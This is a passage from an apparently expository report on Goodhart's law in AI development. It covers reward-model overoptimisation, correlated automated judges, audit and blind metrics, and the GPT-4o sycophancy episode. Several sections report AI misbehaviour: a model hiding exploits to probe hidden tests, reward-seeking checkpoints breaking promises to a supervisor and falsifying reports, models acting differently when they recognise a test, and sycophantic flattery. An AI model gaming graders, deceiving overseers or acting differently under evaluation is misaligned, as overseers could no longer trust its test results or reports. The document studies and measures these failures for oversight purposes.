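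In *extremal* failure, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. The relation may have been only an approximation fitted to ordinary cases, or a different process may take over, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. For example, if longer answers are usually better among a language model's ordinary answers, an automated scorer may learn to reward length, and a model optimised against that scorer keeps adding text after it has stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports over-long answers from experiments in the setting of InstructGPT, an instruction-following model released by OpenAI. To find this failure, an auditor can sort answers by score and ask experts to judge some from each band. If the failure is present, the experts' ratings will rise through the middle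 bands and then level off or fall at the top. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the failure may not appear under weak selection, because the system has not yet reached the region where the relation breaks.

*Causal* failure comes from acting on the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest case, a teacher changes pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Recommendation systems can fail in the same way, though less obviously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, note that large platforms have mostly optimised for clicks, watch time and similar measures, and that critics blame this for spreading misinformation and anger. As with the news app's sensational headlines, a ranking rule that provokes people can raise clicks without raising their interest, even when click counts are ordinary. A randomised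 experiment that records both clicks and later satisfaction would show this as a gain in the first without a gain in the second. A weaker correlation between the two after the change is not enough evidence, because correlations can weaken without any harm. For example, if a teacher trains all pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests may correlate less than before, although nobody is worse off.

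*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with goals of its own. The "cobra effect" is named after a supposed episode in colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The agent can now be the AI system itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test setup. One sign of this failure is that the system does better on checks it can anticipate than on checks it cannot, as when its code passes the known tests but fails new tests of the same requirement. Logs of the system searching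 for the grading script would be more direct evidence.

### What selection on a noisy metric achieves

Regressional failure is unavoidable with an inexact metric, but under simple assumptions we can calculate its cost. Let V be the true value of a candidate, such as a version of a support assistant, and let

M = V + ε.

Suppose that V and the error ε are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of V, given M, is then M/2. This follows from symmetry, because V and ε have the same distribution and add up to M, so on average each contributes half. If the variances differ, the formula is

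E[V | M] = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)).

Suppose a team picks the candidate with the highest M out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. M has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's M averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The winner's expected true value is half of that, or 2.3.

| Candidates | Winner's score M | Winner's true value V | Best V in the pool |
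|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A team that took the 4.6 at face value would get only half the improvement it expected. The winner is still 2.3 standard deviations better than a random candidate, which is 71% of the improvement a perfect metric would have given. Adding more candidates always helps, but by a smaller amount each time.

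M and V correlate at 0.71 across all candidates but at only about 0.30 among the top 1% on M, because these candidates' scores are close together while their errors still vary widely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign, because the correlation among top scorers tends to zero while the goal keeps rising. It proves that the pattern also occurs when the goal and the error are normally distributed and correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. An auditor who compares only launched versions may therefore find a weak correlation even for a metric that has led to good choices.

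### When more selection stops helping

The figures in the table depend on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 has a defect that hugely inflates its score, such as text that makes an automated judge return absurdly high marks. The inflation is unrelated to true value and varies so much that true value hardly affects which defective candidate scores highest. If the pool contains any defective candidates, one of them wins, and its expected true value is 0, the same as for a random pick. A pool of n candidates has a 0.999ⁿ chance of containing none, so the winner's expected true value is the earlier figure multiplied by 0.999ⁿ.

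| Candidates | Chance of no defective candidate | Winner's true value V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

Selecting from a larger pool improves results until the pool has somewhat more than 100 candidates, after which enlarging it reverses the gains. Someone who checked 100 random candidates by hand would have a 90% chance of finding no defects and would probably report a good correlation of about 0.7.

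This example generalizes to *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is likely because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) again models the proxy as true value plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the candidates above a threshold falls back to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. The "catastrophe" in the title is that, in this limit, selection no longer improves average true value at all. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average instead rises without bound.

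El-Mhamdi and Hoang separate a *weak* form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. In their example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed error, the average goal among the selected candidates rises to a plateau as selection tightens. With error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the average rises, peaks and then falls back to where it was before any selection. During the fall, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. This happens because a poor candidate needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it overshoots on average. The highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to poor candidates.

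In this power-law setting, harm can begin once the selected share of candidates falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. This limit is about half of all candidates at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not apply to every proxy. When goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes nearly perfect among the highest-scoring candidates.

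The failure can be worse when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero at every value of the goal, but the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. In a different construction by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. An auditor therefore cannot judge the risk from the thickness of the tail alone.

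El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated choosing among 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a pre-launch test that underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, yet the algorithm with the best test score reached only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best one available reached 56,539. The flaw was deliberate and the model is a toy, so the result isn't evidence about real recommenders. But it shows that a correlation of 0.8 guarantees very little about the algorithm with the best score.

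There is little evidence on whether real metrics have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open *reward models*, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preference. Tens of thousands of scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing that a model could easily exploit. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the researchers observed only the scores, and they think the errors probably depend on true value.

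### How far developers can push a reward model

To find the point where optimising a metric starts to worsen the outcome, a researcher has to measure the outcome at many levels of optimisation, which is expensive when the outcome is human judgement. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true outcome, in place of human judgement. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

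They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, with no training of the language model at all. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to earn higher proxy scores. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in gold score followed these curves:

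best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising, so a team that watched only the proxy would have missed the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

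Normally distributed noise alone cannot explain a peak, because under it the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, which β captures. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and more data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold model is itself a stand-in for what people want, and the curves do not measure any gap between the two.

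Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. To raise the average proxy score by c, a model only has to produce answers that score t about c/t of the time. As t grows, the model's behaviour becomes almost indistinguishable from the starting model's, so the penalty approaches zero while the average proxy score stays c higher.

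*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model. These *direct alignment* algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting models' answers. Removing the explicit score therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the preference data still act as the proxy.

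Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the gain in true reward from D comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pD)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument resembles the best-of-1,000 calculation. D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, and about 2pD of these are relevant to the prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining answers from average ones, so the most that anyone can do is pick the best of the 2pD. If p is 0.01, the ceiling for 600 comparisons stops rising at K = 2.6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 34 answers. For 300,000 comparisons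 it stops at K = 8.7, or the best of about 16,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log D. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log D explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. For an operator, this means the safe amount of optimisation depends on how much outcome data went into the proxy, and the data needed grows much faster than the amount of optimisation it can support. The labels again came from a model, and the researchers leave testing with human preferences to future work.

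### Models that side with their grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, now have evidence that training can produce a disposition towards it. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to help the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

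The researchers therefore set the two in conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers some feature f and a company leadership that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite),

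which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The conflict matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four test environments.

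They then applied the method to four stages of a training run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, but its choices between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

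| Stage of training | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, on falsifying reports, gave the same pattern. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also strengthened the disposition, raising the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The increase during the o3 run was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding environments, and the versions tested were from intermediate stages of training, not the model that OpenAI released.

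In a proxy audit, a good record is weaker evidence if the system may be reward-seeking. Such a system can show perfect agreement between proxy and outcome while the metric rewards what people want, then follow the metric when the two diverge. Reading the system's explanations may not expose this. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

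### Launching the winner is optimisation

A metric can fail this way even if no model trains on it. Best-of-n involves no training, and its gold score also peaked and fell. A company that tests several versions of a system and launches the one with the highest score is doing best-of-n with versions in place of answers. The selection pressure is usually weaker, since few teams test thousands of versions. But even weak optimisation of a measure tends to favour options that the measure overrates, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls "Goodhart's curse".

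Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an assistant. Their true effects on the share of problems solved have a standard deviation of one point, and the test measures each effect with a standard error of one point. On average, the winner will appear to gain 2.6 points but really gain about 1.3, even though the team measured the outcome itself rather than a proxy. Repeating the test with new customers would expose this error, because luck in sampling does not carry over. If the team used a proxy, a version could also inflate its score through a habit such as closing chats early. That error would recur in every test, so only outcome data could reveal it.

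Pressure also builds over successive launches. Suppose a team picks the best of ten versions each month and builds the next ten on the winner. If each month's variances match those in the earlier calculation and the errors belong to the versions themselves, the metric rises by 2.2 and the outcome by 1.1 after one month, and by 26 and 13 after a year. The outcome has still improved, but the system is now far from the versions on which the metric was first checked, so extremal failure becomes more likely. The designers will also notice what wins and propose more of it, perhaps without realising that they are designing for the metric. Favourable results from users before a launch do not rule out these failures. OpenAI had such results for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

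An auditor should ask how many versions the team compared, over how many rounds, and whether anyone has measured the outcome since the first round.

### When the world changed instead

A metric can also drift, meaning that it stops tracking the outcome without anyone gaming it or being under pressure to improve it. Suppose the company in the containment example starts selling a more complicated product. Customers bring harder problems, and more of them give up. The share of contained chats that end in a solution falls from 80% to 71%, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

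An operator can separate drift from the effects of selection by keeping the old version running for a small random group of customers. Suppose the solved share was 80% in January under the old version, and in June it is 71% under the old version and 68% under the new one. Nine of the twelve points lost then come from changes in customers' problems, and three come from the new version. An operator who compared the new version in June with the old one in January would wrongly attribute all twelve points to the new version.

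Comparing users of the new system with users who still have the old one fails if the new system changes conditions for both groups. El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress that a deployed algorithm alters the environment that produces its future data. If publishers rewrite their headlines to suit a new ranking rule, readers who still have the old rule see those headlines too. Satisfaction then drops in both groups, so the damage looks like drift rather than an effect of the new rule.

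The cause matters because the remedies differ. An operator can correct for drift by re-estimating the relation between proxy and outcome from fresh labels, but after gaming, the corrected metric becomes the next target, and fresh labels help with only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the reward model k times during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises by βd log k, which offsets some of the extremal failure but leaves the regressional part unchanged.

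### Why many proxies survive heavy use

One can object that this argument is too broad, since many proxies have remained useful through years of heavy use. Developers train language models against imperfect reward models and get more useful assistants. Blood pressure has remained a good guide to a drug's effect on strokes. T-Tech's support agent closed more conversations while repeat contact fell. The mathematics also supports the objection when errors are light-tailed and independent, because stronger selection then keeps improving the outcome.

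A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, so a gap between a proxy and the outcome it stands for is not enough reason to abandon the proxy. An auditor also needs to know how large the gap is among the highest scorers, and how often changes that raise the proxy lower the outcome. Past experiments can help answer these questions.

But a proxy that has held up so far may still fail under more pressure. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose at first, so a team that stopped before the peak would have concluded that its proxy had held up. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others which suggests that a proxy is unlikely to be safe under every level of pressure. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy reward is unhackable, as Skalse and others define the term, only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

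The list of metrics that survived is also unreliable, because a metric can earn a good reputation where nobody has measured the outcome. In the worked example, containment would have kept its reputation if nobody had followed up the contained chats. Some metrics also survive because their worst errors are rare. If one candidate in 1,000 is defective, a team choosing among 100 would get 1.6 of the 1.8 units it expected and have good reason to trust its metric. The same metric is worthless for choosing among 10,000, or for judging a system that can deliberately search for the defect.

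## Keeping the checking signal separate from the optimised signal

A team that has heavily optimised a metric can only check whether the outcome improved as much by using a second signal. That signal is useful to the extent that it is *independent* of the metric. Its errors must be unrelated to the metric's errors, so that it is no more likely to overrate a version that the metric overrates. The team must also not use it to train or choose versions, because selecting on a signal favours versions which that signal overrates.

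The earlier model of a noisy metric, M = V + ε, shows what shared errors cost. Let the check be C = V + η, where the error η also has variance 1, and let r be the correlation between ε and η. For a candidate with score M, the expected reading of the check is

E[C | M] = M/2 + rM/2.

The first term is the candidate's expected true value, and the second is the error that the check shares with the metric. The top-scoring candidate of 1,000 had, on average, a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. If r is 0, the check reads 2.3 on average, which shows that the score is inflated. If r is 0.5, it reads about 3.4, and if r is 1, it reads 4.6 and reproduces the metric's entire error.

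A check can have a high overall catch rate and still miss most of the faulty versions that the metric overrates. Suppose that a metric gives low scores to 90 of 100 faulty versions and overrates the other ten. A second check catches all of the 90 but only one of the ten, so its overall catch rate is 91%. But the team has already discarded the 90 because of their low scores, so it uses the check only on the remaining ten, where the catch rate is 10%.

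### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a launch that went wrong in roughly this way. OpenAI periodically updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly through reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

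Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the model should not. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward.

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for things like mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Expert testers who talked to the model did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed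 the good metrics against a few testers' unease and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

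OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an early trial with volunteers, and publish the known limitations of each update.

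### Which checks shared a source with the reward

| Check | What it relied on | Source shared with the thumbs reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Yes, users' immediate approval | Good |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets | Not obviously, but none measured sycophancy | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harms caused by malicious users | No, but they looked for other problems | No warning reported |
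| Expert testers | Staff judgement of how the model should behave | No | Some unease |

A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts thumbs-up, whether its answers have become more useful or only more agreeable. Running the test on new users does not help if they like agreement as much as the users whose feedback trained the model. OpenAI's offline evaluations could miss excessive agreement even if they were independent of the thumbs-up reward, because a check also has to be sensitive to the fault. OpenAI does not say who or what graded the chat and personality tests, so the graders may also have shared some of the users' preferences.

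A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could make the launch look safe. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault. The team believes that the A/B test and the offline evaluations each pass 90% of sound updates and 30% of faulty ones. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. If both metrics pass and the testers are uneasy, the odds of a fault are

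(1/9) × (1/3) × (1/3) × 3 = 1/27,

or a probability of about 4%. But if neither metric can tell a sycophantic update from a sound one, both factors of 1/3 become 1. The odds are then 1/3, and the probability is 25%.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, judged that the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' concerns. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI has described one case in which the testers' unease was justified, but has not said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all sound updates, the 25% in the calculation would fall to 12%.

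The evidence that user approval rewards sycophancy is also more mixed than the episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the margin was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

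Thumbs data from real use give more reason for concern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. However, in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had an above-average rate of thumbs-up. The study does not establish that the harmful features caused the approval, but *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associate one facet of sycophancy, excitement, with positive qualities, which could help explain it. Even a slight preference for agreement matters if training amplifies it, and a check with the same preference will score the result as an improvement.

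### Measuring sycophancy in deployment since then

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its next major model to be less sycophantic by scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a training reward. In offline evaluations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users, based on a random sample of answers.

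The live result is stronger evidence than the offline one because it comes from users' own conversations. But although this makes the questions independent of training, the scoring may not be. If the same kind of automated scorer supplied both the reward and the live measurement, the model could have learned forms of flattery that the scorer overlooks. OpenAI does not describe the scorers in enough detail to settle this.

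Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal advice. An automated grader found it in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% otherwise. Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship conversations. In a stress test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's sycophancy rate on relationship advice. Claude graded the answers during training, and a Claude model also graded the conversations for the study. Anthropic checked a small subset by hand. It acknowledges that the grader can err and says it doesn't know how much the new training data contributed.

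Bhattacharjee and colleagues did more to validate their grader, which matched the human majority on 275 of 299 answers. They also found that placing a short user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures are not deployment rates, but a test without such profiles could still understate sycophancy in a product that remembers its users. Outsiders can check little of this themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that, apart from a few company reports, there is little clarity about how chatbots behave at scale.

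### An in-loop metric, an audit metric and a blind metric

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the checking and optimised signals separate. It studied *autonomous research loops*, in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains or configures another model, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves. The experiment used three sets of metrics, shown here for a task in which the language model tries to improve a small model's reasoning.

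| Metric | Who or what reads it | Test in the reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| In-loop | The loop, after every edit | GSM8K, school mathematics problems |
| Audit | An automatic gate, every ten edits | ARC-Easy (science questions) and MATH-500 |
| Blind | Nobody until the run has ended, then once | SVAMP, arithmetic word problems |

The agent never sees the audit scores. The gate uses them to calculate the *faithfulness gap* after t edits,

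Δₜ = (in-loop gain) − (audited gain),

where each gain is the improvement over the starting code. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the gate restores the last version with an acceptable gap and sends the agent a standard notice that contains no scores. He and colleagues also report the ratio of audited gain to in-loop gain, which is 1 when the whole improvement carries over. In the reasoning task, the ordinary loop gained 11.7 points in-loop with a ratio of 0.38, so only about 4.4 points carried over and the gap was about 7.3.

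The full system combined the gate with two rules that discourage the agent from repeatedly proposing the same kind of edit. The ratios are averages over four tasks after 300 edits.

| Loop | Uses the audit metric | Audited gain ÷ in-loop gain | Blind gain ÷ in-loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| With variety rules | No | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| With gate | Yes | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| With both | Yes | 0.79 | 0.74 |

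The full system's in-loop gain was within 2% of the ordinary loop's, so a team watching only the in-loop metric would have seen no reason to prefer it. Variety rules alone did slightly better than the gate alone, which means much of the benefit came from changing what the agent proposed.

A low ratio could simply mean that the tests measure different skills, so He et al. checked the ratio on edits whose value they already knew. Twelve established improvements averaged 0.93, while eight edits designed to raise only the in-loop score averaged 0.11. In one task the gap also widened from about 0.05 after 60 edits to 0.17 after 300, whereas a fixed mismatch between the tests would produce a more constant gap.

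The blind metric is necessary because an audit metric loses some independence each time it influences a choice. A team that keeps the version with the best audit score selects partly for luck, as in the earlier test of 20 versions, so the winning score overstates the gain. The gate leaks much less information about the audit, because it only compares the gap with a threshold, and it restored an earlier version fewer than three times per run on average. The full system's ratio was 0.05 lower on the blind metric than on the audit metric, but the ordinary loop's ratio was also 0.03 lower, and that loop never used the audit metric. He and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to differences between the tests and found no sign of leakage. They still call the audit metric a validation signal and treat the blind results as their main evidence.

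A company with a support assistant could use containment as the in-loop metric, follow-up calls to customers as the audit metric for launch decisions, and a sealed set of recent, expert-assessed cases as the blind metric. If the assistant does poorly on the sealed cases and the team revises it until it passes them, those cases have become an audit metric and the company needs new sealed ones.

Sealing a metric does not remove errors it already shares with the training signal. If OpenAI had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a separate group of users and looked at them only once, after training, those ratings would probably still have favoured the sycophantic model.

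### Judges that make the same mistakes as the model

Automated judges often share errors with the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to judge whether other models' answers were correct. A judge tended to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy.

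Training against such a judge makes the problem worse. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and the judge accepts all the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 83%, while true accuracy is 80%. Training changes the 170 wrong answers that the judge rejects. If half of them become right and the other half become wrong answers that the judge accepts, measured accuracy rises to 100%, but true accuracy rises only to 88.5%. The model has improved, but the judge's error has grown from 3 points to 11.5. An operator can correct the judge's scores with a labelled sample, but labels from before the training would not correct most of this error.

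A judge's instructions can also introduce a shared error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded validating the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with criteria that emphasised each of 20 such values or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The researchers had chosen these 20 values as likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Their separate grader, which used claims already labelled for validity, could detect the increase in inappropriate agreement. A check that reused the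 supportiveness criteria would have scored at least some of that increase as better support.

Reward models can also be biased towards agreeing with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that contained a user's misconception. On roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts, agreeing with the user received a higher average reward than correcting them.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

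n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to judges choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three more capable judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. Using different providers therefore does not guarantee independence. Nor does using a different type of judge, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

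A panel's accuracy matters as well as its independence. A panel of 11 judges, some strong and some weak, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. A team may reasonably prefer the three strong judges for their accuracy, as long as it does not count their agreement as three separate confirmations.

### Tests that the model recognises

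A test can also lose its value if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it believes it is serving a real user and in 1% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is 5 − 4*a* per cent. Training that raises *a* from 50% to 99% lowers the measured rate from 3% to about 1%, while the rate among real users stays at 5%. Running more tests of the same kind makes the measurement more precise but doesn't correct this error. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

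The most direct way to find out whether test results match behaviour in deployment is to forecast misbehaviour before launch and count it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders counted misbehaviour in these answers and, after launch, in the new model's live conversations.

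These simulations were much harder to tell from real use than traditional evaluations were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations and test runs, it labelled as tests 98.9 to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in it. But in tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

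The forecasts were useful, though uneven. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts based on a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave were right in seven, little better than chance. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the simple assumption of unchanged rates in only 11 of 20 categories.

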